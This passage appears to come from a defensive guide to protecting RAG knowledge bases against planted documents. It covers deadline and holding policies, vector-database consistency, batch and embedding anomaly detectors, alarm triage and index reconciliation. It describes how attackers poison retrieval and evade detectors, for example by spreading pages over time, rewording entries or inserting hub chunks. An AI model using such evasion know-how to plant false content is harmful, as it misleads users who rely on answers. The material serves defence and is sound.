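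Some products make part of this choice for the customer. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot describes near real-time indexing of the documents that users create. A Microsoft employee wrote, on an event page posted to Microsoft's community site by Sarah_Gilbert (2024), that new files on shared SharePoint sites were added to the index daily, while edits to files already in it took effect immediately. If that is still true, someone who alters an approved manual can mislead colleagues sooner than someone who uploads a false one. A company that wants to delay edits would have to do so before they reach Copilot, for example by keeping drafts in a folder that Copilot does not search.

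### Holding documents in practice

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents an access rule for its storage service that lets only the malware scanner read a file until the scanner has tagged it with a result. Only the scanner may add the tag. A malware scan would not detect a false return limit, but an operator could use the same arrangement with a tag from the document checks.

An operator can also publish unchecked documents by accident. In one design in AWS's *Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline*, uploading a file to a storage folder starts the checks. Suspicious files go to a second folder for human review, and clean ones stay where they are. The knowledge base indexes new files when it next synchronises with its source folder. If that source is the upload folder and synchronisation starts before the checks finish, the knowledge base will index an unchecked file. It should therefore read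 from a separate folder that receives only files that have passed the checks.

When a document replaces an earlier version, the old version should stay searchable until the new one passes its checks, and the system should then switch them in one step. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's metadata and updating its embedding when two systems held them. Storing both in one database transaction removed the gap. A few milliseconds matter little next to the checking time, but a transaction also prevents a failure from leaving the switch half-finished.

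Holding new documents also delays corrections. If the old version is dangerous, for example because it gives instructions for a product the supplier has recalled, staff can hide it immediately and let the assistant reply that it has no current information. Hiding a document needs the same approval as publishing one, because an attacker would also want to remove true passages.

### A deadline that does not depend on the checker

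Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed and tested a deadline policy in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*. Their system records each item's state in the control store, a small database separate from the vector database.

| State | Can a search return the item? | How the item enters this state |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional | Yes | It arrives and passes a quick first check |
| Trusted | Yes | The full checks approve it, before or after the deadline |
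| Hidden | No | The deadline passes without an approval |
| Revoked | No | An operator or a later alert withdraws it after approval |

A document must pass checks on both its source and its content to be approved, so a valid signature cannot make up for suspicious text. The retriever selects the top-*k* from provisional and trusted documents without favoring either. An operator who already ranks documents by trust could give provisional ones a lower weight, although Xu and colleagues did not test this.

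The program that enforces deadlines runs separately from the checker. If the two shared a queue, an expiring document would wait behind every document still awaiting a check, and the program would miss deadlines just when the checker was overloaded. In a simulation with a heavy backlog, unchecked documents stayed visible for about 50 times the deadline with a shared queue, and for about the length of the deadline when the program ran separately.

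A checker sometimes reaches a verdict just before the deadline but records it just after. The system uses the recorded time. For example, if the deadline is 1 second and the checker reaches a positive verdict at 0.98 seconds but records it at 1.01, the system hides the item at 1 second and makes it visible again, as trusted, at 1.01. A slow checker therefore cannot extend an item's provisional period, and no item gets a second one.

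Hiding an item also takes time. If *T* is the deadline, counted from the moment the item becomes visible, and δ is the delay between the deadline and the moment when searches stop returning the item, then

unvetted exposure ≤ *T* + δ.

With a deadline of 1 second and a hiding delay of 0.43 seconds, an unchecked document is visible for at most 1.43 seconds, 43% longer than the deadline. If customers ask the invented help desk 12 questions an hour about returns, the chance that one arrives in that time is about 1 in 210. However, 0.43 seconds is roughly the 95th percentile of the delays the team measured, so about one hide in twenty could take longer. An operator who needs a firm limit has to calculate it from the longest delay the system allows.

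The limit also fails if the scheduler stops, because nothing then hides the provisional items. The search program can guard against this by comparing each provisional item's deadline with the current time.

The limit also applies to each document separately, so an attacker can send a slightly altered copy whenever the last one expires. If each copy lasts 1.43 seconds, keeping one visible at all times would take about 2,500 documents an hour. That is 60 times the invented help desk's normal intake and hard to overlook. With a one-hour deadline, 24 documents a day would be enough. Long deadlines therefore need a limit on how many provisional documents each source may have, and a source whose documents keep failing should lose provisional visibility.

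### Exposure during a backlog

Xu and colleagues compared the four policies on 600 posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of old internet discussions. They built five workloads, each with its own planted passages and target questions, and asked each question eight times. The deadline was 1 second. In this comparison, the simulated checker never made a mistake but had a backlog of several seconds.

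A poisoned retrieval is a search that returns a planted passage. The median number of poisoned retrievals per workload was 49 when the system published every document immediately, 34 when it checked without a deadline, 7 when it checked with one, and 0 when it held documents until they passed the checks. Without a backlog, the median was 3 with or without a deadline, because the checks finished before the deadline.

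The drop from 34 to 7 poisoned retrievals depends on the chosen settings. Planted passages stayed visible for about 4.7 seconds without a deadline and 1 second with it, so one would expect a roughly fivefold reduction. A longer backlog would have made the deadline look more effective. Poisoned retrievals also rose roughly in proportion to the deadline, with 1, 3, 7 and 14 at 0.15, 0.3, 1 and 2 seconds.

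During the backlog, provisional visibility with a deadline gained each clean document only about one second in the search results. With holding, a clean document first appeared after 6.3 seconds during the backlog and after 0.62 seconds without one. With the deadline, it appeared within 3 milliseconds, but during the backlog all six clean documents in every workload expired before their checks finished. Five of the six returned before the measurements ended, after a median gap of 5.3 seconds. A typical clean document was therefore visible for 1 second, missing for 5.3 seconds, and back at about the time when holding would have released it.

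To avoid these gaps, an operator can set the deadline above the usual checking time or add checking capacity, but a longer deadline lengthens the exposure to planted text. Human review hardly fits this policy, because a deadline long enough for someone to read the document leaves it unchecked in the search results for minutes or hours.

The planted passages also appeared for 12% to 38% of other questions on the same subject, but for none of 40 unrelated questions. The experiment covered only the search results, so it does not show how many false answers a language model would have given. It also lasted only seconds and ran on a single machine. The limit on exposure follows from the design, so it should also hold for longer deadlines. However, Xu and colleagues did not test a system with several servers, where clocks can differ and some copies of the index can lag.

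### When the checker approves a planted document

A deadline has no effect once the checker approves a document. The document is then marked trusted and remains searchable until somebody withdraws it. If the checker at the invented help desk approves a ticket that gives a 90-day return limit, that ticket could mislead customers for months, whether the deadline was one second or one hour. Holding documents until the checker approves them has the same weakness, because a document approved by mistake still becomes searchable.

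Xu and colleagues measured this effect by making the simulated checker approve some planted items. The median number of poisoned retrievals was 7 with no false approvals, and rose to 9, 13 and 15 with one, two and three. It would have kept rising if the measurements had run longer.

They then replaced the simulation with the decisions of a real detector, which measures how similar a passage's two halves are and how far the passage is from the ten most similar posts. The detector caught 125 of 128 planted passages (98%) from the kind of attack it was built for, but only 4 of 64 (6%) from a different kind that included natural-looking text. It also refused 65 of 320 clean items (20%).

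At that rate, the invented help desk would refuse about 203 of its 1,000 documents a day if nearly all of them were clean. Reading the refused documents at five minutes each would take almost 17 hours, in addition to the 85 reviews already planned. If one document a day were planted, at most one of the refusals would be correct. The rate comes from newsgroup posts and could be quite different for tickets or policies.

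In a replay of its decisions on 300 new items, the detector wrongly approved 38 and wrongly refused 29. All 38 were still searchable at the end under every policy that used the detector, including holding. The 29 clean items never appeared under holding, while the policies with provisional visibility showed them briefly and then removed them.

The detector made 99% of its decisions in less than 50 milliseconds. If an operator has enough capacity to run such a check without a queue, holding new documents until they are checked adds very little delay, and the case for making them provisionally searchable is weak.

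### Hidden documents that a search still returns

To enforce the hidden state, the search program can check each result against the control store and discard the hidden ones, or the database can exclude them during the search. The hiding delay depends on the method. The poisoning experiment used the control store, where hiding takes effect almost immediately. The 0.43-second figure comes from a separate test in which Milvus did the filtering.

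Milvus can keep several copies of its data, and a search may reach a copy that has not yet received the latest change. Xie and Li (2022), in *Understanding Consistency Level in the Milvus Vector Database*, connect this to a common puzzle, in which data a user has deleted still appears in results. The read-consistency level controls this by setting how recent the data must be before a search may run. *Consistency Level*, by Zilliz, the company behind Milvus, describes four levels. Xu and colleagues tested each with 200 hidden items, both with and without a backlog.

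| Level | What a search waits for | Hidden items in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | All changes up to the present | Never returned |
| Session | Changes that the same program made | Never returned |
| Bounded (the default) | Changes up to a slightly earlier time | Retrievable for about 0.3 seconds at the median, 0.4 at the 95th percentile |
| Eventually | Nothing | About the same as Bounded |

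Strong is the safest choice if the database does the filtering. Session only guarantees that a program's searches reflect its own changes, so its good result may not carry over to a deployment where one program hides documents and another runs the searches. Bounded could also do worse than it did in the test, because its default tolerance is 5 seconds according to Zilliz's *ConsistencyLevel*, a reference page for programmers. An operator who wants a cautious limit should therefore allow 6 seconds in the worked example instead of 1.43.

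The stronger levels make users wait instead. The slowest 5% of searches under Strong and Session took about 0.42 seconds or more, so hiding a document may have taken just as long to take effect but finished before the search did. Operators can set the level for each search, but using Strong only for sensitive questions would leave hidden documents retrievable in all other searches. The delay measurement comes from one run on one machine with Milvus 2.4.15, and a repeat on a second machine was too unstable to give an estimate. Operators should therefore measure the delay on their own version by hiding a harmless document and searching for it repeatedly.

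Other databases have similar delays. Pinecone's *Check data freshness* explains that new or changed records can take a moment to show up in searches. In its serverless indexes, every write gets a number, and every search result carries the number of the latest write it reflects. If write 5 hides a document and a search result carries number 4, the result may still include that document, so the program should repeat the search.

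Filtering through the control store avoids the delay but can leave too few results, because hidden chunks still count toward the number the database returns. Suppose the system needs five chunks and requests ten. If six of the ten are hidden, only four remain. In general, a system that requests α times as many chunks as it needs gets too few when the hidden share of those chunks exceeds 1 − 1/α.

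Xu and colleagues hid 30% of all items and requested twice as many chunks as needed. They found that 0.7% of searches returned too few visible chunks when the hidden items were spread at random, and 8% did when the hidden items were clustered by subject. In a worst case, with hidden items chosen to match the questions, 26% of searches returned too few. Requesting four times as many chunks as needed solved the problem in all three cases but added database work, which the team did not measure.

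An attacker could try to cause that worst case by submitting many documents on one subject that all fail their checks. The system would hide them, but they would still crowd out genuine chunks before the filter ran. An operator who holds documents until they pass can avoid this by keeping them out of the vector database until then. Under a deadline policy, a regular job should delete documents that have failed.

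### Policies for the invented help desk

| Source (invented deployment) | Policy | While a document waits |
|---|---|---|
| Policy repository | Hold until a second person approves | The previous version stays searchable |
| Company wiki | Hold until the automatic checks pass, or a person clears a flagged page | The previous version stays searchable |
| Customer tickets | Hold in the same way | The assistant answers from policies and older tickets |
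| Supplier pages | Hold in the same way, with a possible exception for outage notices | The previous version stays searchable |

In the invented deployment, a deadline might be worthwhile only for outage notices. Suppose the ingester fetches one supplier's status page every minute and the automatic checks take 20 seconds. On average, the notices would be 30 seconds old when they became searchable with provisional visibility and 50 seconds old with holding. A 60-second deadline would allow for a moderately slow checker, but a false notice, such as one with a fraudulent support number, could then reach customers for a minute before the system hid it. The company could reasonably decide that making notices searchable 20 seconds sooner is not worth that risk, and hold them too.

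## Watching for unusual ingestion batches

The checks described so far examine one document at a time, and a well-written false page can pass all of them. Some attacks use several such pages, as when Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each target question. Texts that support the same false answer tend to resemble each other and compete for the same places in the search results. An operator who compares whole batches may notice these patterns even when each page looks harmless.

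### What to record for each batch

Provenance records already give each document's time, author, source and ingesting identity, so the first five measures in the table are simple counts. The last four need the text or the embeddings.

| Measure | How to calculate it | A harmless reason for a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | New and changed documents per run, day and month | A product launch |
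| Time | Share of documents that arrive outside the source's usual hours | A deadline |
| Ingesting identity | Credentials and network addresses that wrote the batch | A new server |
| New authors | Share of documents whose author has never written to this source | New staff |
| Edits to old documents | Changed documents that nobody had touched for a year | An annual policy review |
| Near-duplicates | Share of documents that have most of their wording in common with another | A template |
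| Cross-references | Links and mentions between documents in the batch | A manual in several parts |
| Tightness | For each document, the number of others in the batch with a cosine similarity above 0.90 | Several pages about one new product |
| Places in the top-k | Search results that the batch would take over for a fixed list of questions | A real change to a popular policy |

Not every measure suits every source. The share of documents from new authors is very useful for the hypothetical help desk's policy repository, which has six editors, but not for customer tickets, nearly all of which come from new authors. The count of edits to old documents is the main defence here against someone who alters an approved manual, because changing a number in the text barely moves its embedding and leaves the tightness measure almost unchanged. Standard footers and legal notices should not count toward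 tightness or near-duplicates, or every page from the same department will look suspicious.

For the last measure, the invented help desk could use 200 questions: the 150 that customers ask most often, and 50 for which a false answer would be expensive, such as those about refunds, bank details and support numbers. People should choose the questions, because a program that automatically picked recent ones would let an attacker influence the list by asking questions.

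The program can calculate this measure before making the new documents searchable. It stores the *k*-th best score for each question and counts the new chunks that score higher. At four chunks per document, the invented help desk's 1,000 daily documents require 800,000 comparisons, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds.

The operator also has to calculate the measures over more than one period. The invented policy ingester runs every hour and fetches fewer than two documents per run on average, so five planted pages could easily arrive in five separate runs. Each run would look normal, but the day's total would include all five pages.

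### Setting a baseline for each source

The hypothetical help desk normally receives 300 tickets and 40 policy documents a day. Receiving 300 policy documents in one day would be an emergency, so each source needs its own average and normal spread.

An average can also hide a weekly pattern. If the six policy editors work only on weekdays, an average of 40 documents a day means 56 on each working day and none at the weekend. An alarm set for that average would go off on more than one working day in three and would miss 30 documents that arrived on a Sunday. The baseline for each day should come from the same day in other weeks and, for busy sources, from the same hours of that day.

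The length of the baseline period involves a compromise, since a short period gives a noisy average and a long one includes out-of-date behaviour. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, works this out for a detector that protects the long-term memory of AI agents, and the same reasoning applies to document counts. If the count varies by σ from day to day and its true average drifts by Δ a day, the error of an average over *m* days is roughly

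σ/√*m* + *m*Δ/2,

which is smallest at *m* = (σ/Δ)^(2/3). Suppose σ is 6.3 documents and the average grows by one document every 20 days, so that Δ is 0.05. The best period is then about 25 days.

Thresholds for similarity measures need enough examples too. Gowda's upper limit on the error in MEMSAD's threshold falls from 0.044 with 50 clean entries to 0.022 with 200, so halving the limit takes four times as many entries. The measured error with 200 entries was 0.014.

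If the baseline is continually updated with new data, an attacker who adds slightly more each week can make those additions part of what counts as normal. The operator should therefore also keep a fixed baseline from a period that staff have reviewed, and investigate when the two diverge.

### Five planted pages on a normal day

Suppose an insider in the invented deployment adds five false pages about the return limit to the policy repository, on a day that would otherwise have brought about 40 documents. If documents arrive independently of each other, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the average:

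√40 ≈ 6.3.

An alarm set three standard deviations above the average would sound at 40 + 3 × 6.3 ≈ 59 documents. Chance alone would set it off about once a year. Adding the five planted pages raises the day's count by 5 / 6.3 ≈ 0.8 standard deviations, so the alarm would sound on only about 2% of the days when they are added.

Real counts usually vary more than this, because editors tend to publish related pages together. If the variance were four times the average, the standard deviation would be 12.6, the alarm threshold would rise to 78, and the five pages would amount to 0.4 standard deviations. A volume alarm is still worth having because it takes almost no effort to run and will detect a very large batch of documents, but it will not detect a batch of five.

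The same five pages are much easier to detect by their similarity to one another, provided the program looks for small groups. The day's 45 documents form 990 pairs, of which only ten consist of two planted pages. If ordinary pairs have an average similarity of 0.40 and the planted pairs 0.95, the average for the whole batch rises from 0.400 to 0.406, too little to notice. Counting each document's close neighbours works better. If no document in the invented policy repository normally has more than one same-day neighbour with a similarity above 0.90, the planted pages stand out because each has four.

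A second sign is the number of top-k places that new documents take. Suppose the fifth-best chunk for the invented question about returns scores 0.70, and each planted page scores 0.86. All five places would go to documents that arrived that day. On a normal day, new policy pages take at most one place for any question on the list, not counting new versions of existing pages.

Neither measure helps much against an attack that needs only one text, such as CorruptRAG, because a single page has no group and takes only one place in the top five. The page may still stand out if it comes from an unexpected source, such as a ticket that enters the top five for a question normally answered from policy pages. The program should therefore record the source of every new entry. If a lone false page comes from the expected source, the claim check and the human reviewer have to catch it.

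A related pattern is a chunk that appears in the results for many unrelated questions. Cisco's *Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised* calls such chunks hubs and cites research in which one crafted hub ranked first for over 84% of the test questions. Cisco measures how far a chunk's number of appearances exceeds the normal range and how widely those appearances spread across subjects. The second measure helps distinguish a planted hub from a genuine page on a popular subject, which should appear mostly for questions about that subject. On the invented list of 200 questions, an equally strong hub would rank first for about 168.

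### How well embedding tests have worked

Published results for detectors that use embeddings range from nearly perfect to no better than chance. Much of the difference comes from what each detector treats as unusual.

Raji, who founded an AI security consultancy in Sweden, obtained one of the more encouraging results in a 2026 laboratory test. He describes the test under the username aminerj in *Document poisoning in RAG systems*, a Hacker News discussion. A Chroma database held five legitimate documents and three planted ones, which changed a financial figure from $24.7 million to $8.3 million. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the false figure 95% of the time, even though the correct document was also in its prompt.

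Raji then tried five defences. According to daily.dev's *Document poisoning in RAG systems*, a summary of his article, cleaning the text at ingestion had no effect. Stricter instructions to the model lowered the attack's success rate to 85%. Embedding anomaly detection at ingestion lowered it to 20% by itself, and all five defences together lowered it to 10%. He identifies three signs of the planted batch that a program can detect without judging the content: the documents arrive at the same time, lie close together in embedding space and refer to each other.

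The test shows that the signal exists, but the effect is unlikely to be as strong in a large index, because three similar documents are easy to spot among eight. Five legitimate documents were also too few to measure false alarms usefully. Raji calls the 95% a best case for the attacker and suggests that a larger collection would require proportionally more planted documents. The PoisonedRAG results contradict that suggestion, since a larger collection helps the defender only if it adds passages that compete for the same question.

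One reader objected that the method has to compare each new chunk with every chunk in the database, and that genuine documents often overlap, as one person's collected interviews would. The first point is not a serious obstacle, because a vector database is designed to find the nearest chunks without comparing them all. For the invented help desk, this means about 4,000 extra searches a day. The second point is more serious, because a baseline for each source allows for the usual overlap but makes the alarm less sensitive in sources where people repeat themselves.

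In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that genuine medical documents are less similar to the questions they answer than one might expect. With one embedding model, the average angle between the embeddings of a question and its document was around 70 degrees. Planted texts were much closer to the question. Ordinary distance between embeddings did not separate the two groups, so they used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the clean documents vary in each direction. They later presented this approach at the ICML 2025 conference.

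For example, suppose clean documents have a standard deviation of 0.10 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A new document that lies 0.05 from the average in the first direction is unremarkable, at half a standard deviation. The same 0.05 in the second direction is five standard deviations, although the ordinary distance is identical. For an embedding *x*, the score is

*s*(*x*) = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ),

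where μ is the average embedding of a set of known clean documents and Σ describes how they vary. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so Σ is often impossible to invert reliably from the available documents. Xian and colleagues therefore mix it with a simpler matrix that assumes equal variation in every direction:

Σ = (1 − β)*S* + β (tr *S* / *d*) *I*,

where *S* is the measured covariance, tr *S* is the sum of its variances, *d* is the number of dimensions, *I* is the identity matrix, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture.

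The detector was nearly perfect in almost all of the team's medical tests and removed over 95% of PoisonedRAG's texts. Its threshold is the 95th percentile of the clean documents' scores, so it flags about 5% of clean documents by design. At that rate, the invented help desk would have 50 false alarms a day. The method also protects only a chosen set of questions for which the operator already has clean documents, and a genuine page on a new subject could easily score as an outlier. It would suit the 50 sensitive questions better than the whole index.

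MEMSAD also compares new text with questions, but with questions that users have recently asked. It scores a new memory entry *c* as

*s*(*c*) = ½ (highest similarity to a recent question) + ½ (average similarity to recent questions),

and rejects the entry if the score is more than two standard deviations above the average for clean entries. This takes about 2 milliseconds. Gowda proves that if an attacker gradually moves an entry's embedding to lower its highest similarity to a question, the entry also becomes harder to retrieve. The proof covers that half of the score exactly and the combined score only under a further assumption.

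Gowda tested the detector, MEMSAD, on 1,000 synthetic entries and three attacks. It caught 40% of the entries planted by an attacker who can only talk to the agent, and 20% of those planted in a single conversation. Both attacks were weak to begin with, since the agent retrieved their entries for 14% and 7% of the target questions. In the third attack, which reached the agent every time, the attacker writes directly to the memory and uses a trigger phrase. MEMSAD caught none of these entries at first, but caught all of them once Gowda calibrated it with questions that contained the trigger. A defender would normally see such questions only after the attack had started.

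Three other detectors combined caught everything without a false alarm, but this result depends heavily on one of them, which checks for a hidden watermark that the system adds to every legitimate entry. This check has half the total weight, and an alarm requires more than half, so the other two detectors cannot raise one alone. An entry that an insider writes through the normal route would receive a valid watermark.

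Gowda also tested an attacker who knows the detector and rewords the entries to avoid it, and reports that 80% to 100% of them then escaped detection and were retrieved no less often. The detector would probably have missed many of these entries anyway, since the rewording changed the similarity by only 0.01 to 0.02, which is enough to help only entries that were already close to the threshold.

Among these tests of batch and memory detectors, the one with the largest collections of real documents gave the least encouraging results. In *Vectorising Tabular Data for RAG and Vector Database Validation*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Källman and Sjödahl (2026) worked with an assistant for the Swedish public sector. They planted prompt injections and hate speech among 16,828 chunks of government documents and 5,537 chunks from the country's media authority, then looked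 for outliers with two standard methods. HDBSCAN groups dense regions of the embedding space and flags points outside them, while Isolation Forest flags points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. The table gives the results for 300 prompt injections among the government documents.

| Method | Planted chunks caught | Clean chunks flagged | Flags that were correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
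| HDBSCAN | 39.0% | 36.8% | 1.9% | 66 s |
| Isolation Forest | 22.7% | 21.4% | 1.9% | 52 s |
| Instruction detector on every chunk | 64.0% | 1.0% | 55.0% | 2,073 s |
| HDBSCAN, then instruction detector | 28.3% | 0.7% | 42.1% | 825 s |
| Isolation Forest, then instruction detector | 13.3% | 0.1% | 63.5% | 440 s |

On their own, both outlier methods flagged planted chunks barely more often than clean ones. Choosing chunks at random would have been correct about 1.8% of the time. The result is even weaker because Källman and Sjödahl had tuned the methods on the same planted chunks. HDBSCAN did somewhat better on hate speech in the government documents, flagging planted chunks twice as often as clean ones.

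Källman and Sjödahl recommend the two-stage methods because they are faster, but the time saved hardly matters to an operator who checks only new material. At the speed in the table, the instruction detector would take about eight minutes to check all 4,000 chunks that the hypothetical help desk receives in a day. Using HDBSCAN first would miss more than half of the attacks that the detector can catch on its own.

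These results don't refute Raji's, because the two tests looked for nearly opposite patterns. His planted documents formed a tight group. The thesis used prompt injections drawn at random from a public dataset, so they had little in common, and it searched the whole index for isolated points. An outlier detector can treat five nearly identical planted pages as a normal dense region and let them through. Källman and Sjödahl allowed for this in one variant by sampling chunks from each group and examining the whole group if a sample looked malicious. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) also looks for groups of similar passages, but it searches the results for each question, after the documents have entered the index.

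Searching batches for small, tight groups therefore has better support than searching for outliers, although that support comes from a very small test. The detector that Xu and colleagues used caught nearly all of one kind of planted passage but almost none of another, which is a further reason not to depend on a single measure.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In the invented deployment, the policy, wiki and ticket ingesters each produce one batch an hour, or 72 a day in total. The supplier crawler produces a separate batch for each supplier with changed pages, about 128 a day, which brings the total to 200. Suppose one batch in 20,000 contains planted documents, or one every 100 days, and the detector catches 90% of bad batches and wrongly flags 1% of good ones.

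In 20,000 batches, the detector raises 0.9 correct alarms on average and about 200 false ones. The share of correct alarms is

0.9 / (0.9 + 200) ≈ 1/223.

The percentage of correct flags in the Chalmers thesis needs the same adjustment. The instruction detector's flags were right 55% of the time because nearly 2% of the chunks were planted. If one chunk in 20,000 were planted, about one flag in 300 would be right.

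Only one alarm in 223 is a real attack, but the system raises just two alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to examine, staff will spend 20 minutes a day on them, or about 37 hours for every real attack found. Many companies would accept that for a help desk that gives financial advice. The greater danger is that staff who have seen 200 false alarms will dismiss the next one without examining it.

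A second measure can considerably improve the odds that an alarm is real. Before any alarm, the odds that a batch is bad are 1 to 19,999. The first alarm multiplies them by 90% / 1% = 90, which gives 1 to 222. Suppose the second measure catches 90% of bad batches and flags 5% of good ones. If its errors are independent of the first measure's, an alarm from it multiplies the odds by another 18, so about one double alarm in 13 is real. Requiring both alarms reduces false alarms from two a day to one every ten days, but catches only 81% of bad batches.

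It is hard to find two measures whose false alarms are independent. When a department imports an old manual, volume, near-duplicates, cross-references and tightness all rise together, even though the import is harmless. If half of the first measure's false alarms also set off the second, only about one double alarm in 124 is real, which is little better than using the first measure alone. The second measure should therefore have different causes of error. Tightness combines well with the number of top-k places a batch takes for sensitive questions, because most imported manuals don't change the answer to a question about refunds.

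Cases that trigger two alarms should get attention first, but a single strong alarm should still reach someone the same day. Otherwise the operator misses the 9% of attacks that only the first measure catches. Staff should also record what they find in each case. Raji agrees with a reader that honest errors and outdated documents are a more common risk than attacks, and an alarm about five contradictory pages is useful even if a well-meaning colleague wrote them.

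### Holding a batch and pausing a source

An alarm should automatically quarantine the batch. This causes little disruption in the invented deployment, where every document already waits for its checks and the old versions stay searchable. Pausing a whole source is more disruptive, so it needs stronger grounds.

Some events justify an immediate pause because they almost never happen legitimately. Examples are a write with the policy credential from an unknown address, documents without provenance records, and an unscheduled run. Detecting these events doesn't require a baseline of normal activity.

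For statistical alarms, the operator could pause a source after two held batches in one day. With 24 policy batches a day and a false-alarm rate of 1%, this rule would wrongly stop the policy ingester about once every six weeks. Applied to all 128 supplier batches, it would wrongly stop the crawler on more than one day in three. The program should therefore count alarms for each supplier separately and pause only the supplier that reaches two.

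Whoever handles the alarm needs a short, fixed procedure:

1. Check whether anyone announced the change in advance.
2. Read the documents in the suspicious group side by side, along with the questions whose results they would change.
3. Compare their claims with the current policy.
4. Ask the named author about the change, using contact details already on file.
5. Release or reject the documents, and record the reason.

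The system should not release a held batch automatically after a set time, because an attacker could wait for the release, for example over a weekend. An attacker might also provoke alarms to exhaust the staff or delay a correction. For urgent documents, the operator can let two people approve a single page while the rest of the source remains paused. It also helps to test the procedure every month by submitting five harmless, nearly identical pages to quarantine. If nobody asks about them, either the alarm is not working or the staff have stopped reading it.

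### Slow attacks, imitation and honest migrations

An attacker can avoid a batch alarm by spreading documents over time. Longer periods help, but not for every measure. If an attacker adds *a* documents a day to a source that averages λ, the excess after *m* days is

*a*√*m* / √λ

standard deviations. For one extra document a day in the invented policy repository, it takes 360 days to reach three. The volume alarm is therefore no defence against a patient attacker.

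Checking for similarity works better against slow attacks, because five pages that give the same false return limit resemble each other whether they arrive in an hour or over five weeks. The program can compare each new document with everything from the same source in the last 90 days. But among about 3,600 documents, legitimate groups of similar pages are larger and more common, so the alarm threshold has to be higher. The alarm also comes late. If the fifth page triggers it, the first may have been searchable for a month, and one false page is often enough to cause a wrong answer. A longer comparison period mainly limits how long a slow attack can continue.

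Attackers can also write text that looks like the operator's own. *Through the Stealth Lens* (ICML 2026) argues that existing attacks make no attempt at stealth, which suggests that published detection rates are too optimistic. The paper also points out that imitation has a limit, because if a few planted passages determine the answer, they must influence the model more than the genuine ones do, and that influence can be measured when the model answers. A similar limit applies at ingestion, because a planted page must reach the top-k for its target question, however natural its style. Its ranking shows up in the results for questions on the operator's list, but this check would miss an attack on a question that is not on the list.

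Legitimate migrations can cause false alarms, because thousands of similar documents arrive at once under a new identity. Staff should announce each migration beforehand, giving the source, the time, the ingesting identity and the hashes of all the documents. Someone other than the person running the migration should approve the announcement. This is better than turning the alarms off, which would give an attacker a chance to add documents unnoticed.

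The announcement can even make detection easier. Suppose the invented company moves 12,000 old wiki pages into the index and 12,005 documents arrive. On a normal day, five extra documents would be too few to stand out from random variation. Here, the program knows exactly how many to expect, and it can hold the five whose hashes are not on the list while it lets the other 12,000 through. The hashes match only if the files don't change after hashing, so staff have to compute them after any conversion.

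A planted page that was already in the old wiki would be on the list and pass the check. The top-k measure should therefore stay on during a migration, and its alarms should go to someone who knows which answers the migration is supposed to change.

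## Auditing what is already in the index

The checks described so far examine documents as they enter the index, so the documents already there need a separate audit. The invented help desk has 500,000 chunks in its index, many of them added before its checks existed, and a few planted pages will get past any check. A program can compare every chunk with its source, but people can read only a small fraction, so the auditor has to choose carefully which ones to read. The auditor should have a read-only credential and should not be someone who can add documents.

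### Comparing the index with its sources

The audit begins with reconciliation, a comparison of the index with its source systems to find extra, missing or changed items.

1. List every chunk by querying the database directly.
2. Match each chunk to its provenance record, and each record to a live document in the source system.
3. Recompute the hash of the stored text and compare it with the record. A difference means that the chunk changed inside the index.
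4. Fetch the source document, process it with the parser version named in the record, and compare the hashes again. A difference here means that the source changed after ingestion.
5. Work in the other direction, from source to index, to find live documents that have no chunks.
6. Sort the mismatches and give each group to someone who can explain it.

The list of chunks has to come from the database because ingestion tools record only what they wrote. The toolkit LangChain, for example, keeps a register of each document's hash, write time and source. According to its documentation, the register does not cover anything another program put into the database, so it would miss a chunk that an attacker wrote directly to the database.

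| Mismatch | What the comparison finds | Usual cause | Cause to rule out | Who resolves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orphan | A record whose document is no longer at its address, with no sign that anyone deleted it | A renamed folder, a disconnected source, or chunks left over from an old version | A source that existed just long enough to supply a false document | The connector's owner |
| Silent edit | Text that differs from its recorded hash, with no new version on record | A missed update or a new parser | A change made directly in the database | The database administrator or the document's owner, then the security team if neither can explain it |
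| Deleted at source | A chunk whose document the source system has deleted | A connector that does not copy deletions | An attacker who removed the original to hide where the chunk came from | The document's owner confirms the deletion, and the connector's owner removes the chunk |
| No record | A chunk without provenance | An old script or migration | A direct write with a stolen key | The security team |
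| Missing | A live document without chunks | A failed ingestion run | Someone who deleted a true passage so that a false one would rank higher | The connector's owner |

An index is likely to contain many documents that have been deleted at source. According to Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage*, Azure AI Search automatically detects changed files but not deleted ones. To detect deletions, the operator has to set up a deletion policy before the first indexing run. The policy doesn't work when one file produces several index entries, as happens with chunking, so the operator must delete those entries through a separate request.

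Users have reported that deleted documents can remain in the index. *Azure AI Search native soft delete doesn't work when chunk skill added* (Cherny, 2024) describes an indexer that detected a deleted file but left its chunks in place, apparently because their keys had extra suffixes. In another forum post, *Does deletion of a document in blob will delete the documents data*, lakshmi (2024) reported still getting answers from a deleted document after resetting and rerunning the indexer. These are individual reports, but they describe a real danger. Staff could delete a false page and believe they had fixed the problem while the assistant still quotes it.

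An indexer can also miss updates for ordinary reasons. Renaming a folder in one kind of Azure storage does not change the timestamps of the files inside, so the indexer does not process them again. It can miss a restored file for the same reason. Comparing hashes finds changed text even when the timestamp has not changed.

A reconciliation program should report mismatched documents instead of deleting them. *Indexing modes*, from the workplace search company Glean, gives the example of a source that returns only 12 of its 10,000 pages because of a temporary error. A program that treats those 12 as the full list will delete the other 9,988. LangChain warns of the same mistake. The program should therefore stop if a source suddenly lists far fewer documents than before. Automatic deletion would also destroy evidence of an attack.

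Suppose the invented help desk's first reconciliation has these results:

| Result (invented deployment) | Chunks |
|---|---|
| Match their record and source | 486,400 |
| No record | 9,000 |
| Deleted at source | 3,100 |
| Orphans | 1,460 |
| Silent edits | 40 |

The 40 silent edits deserve attention first. If a parser update explains 36 of them, a person can examine the other four within the hour. Hashing all the chunks takes seconds, but fetching the roughly 125,000 source documents takes about three and a half hours at ten per second.

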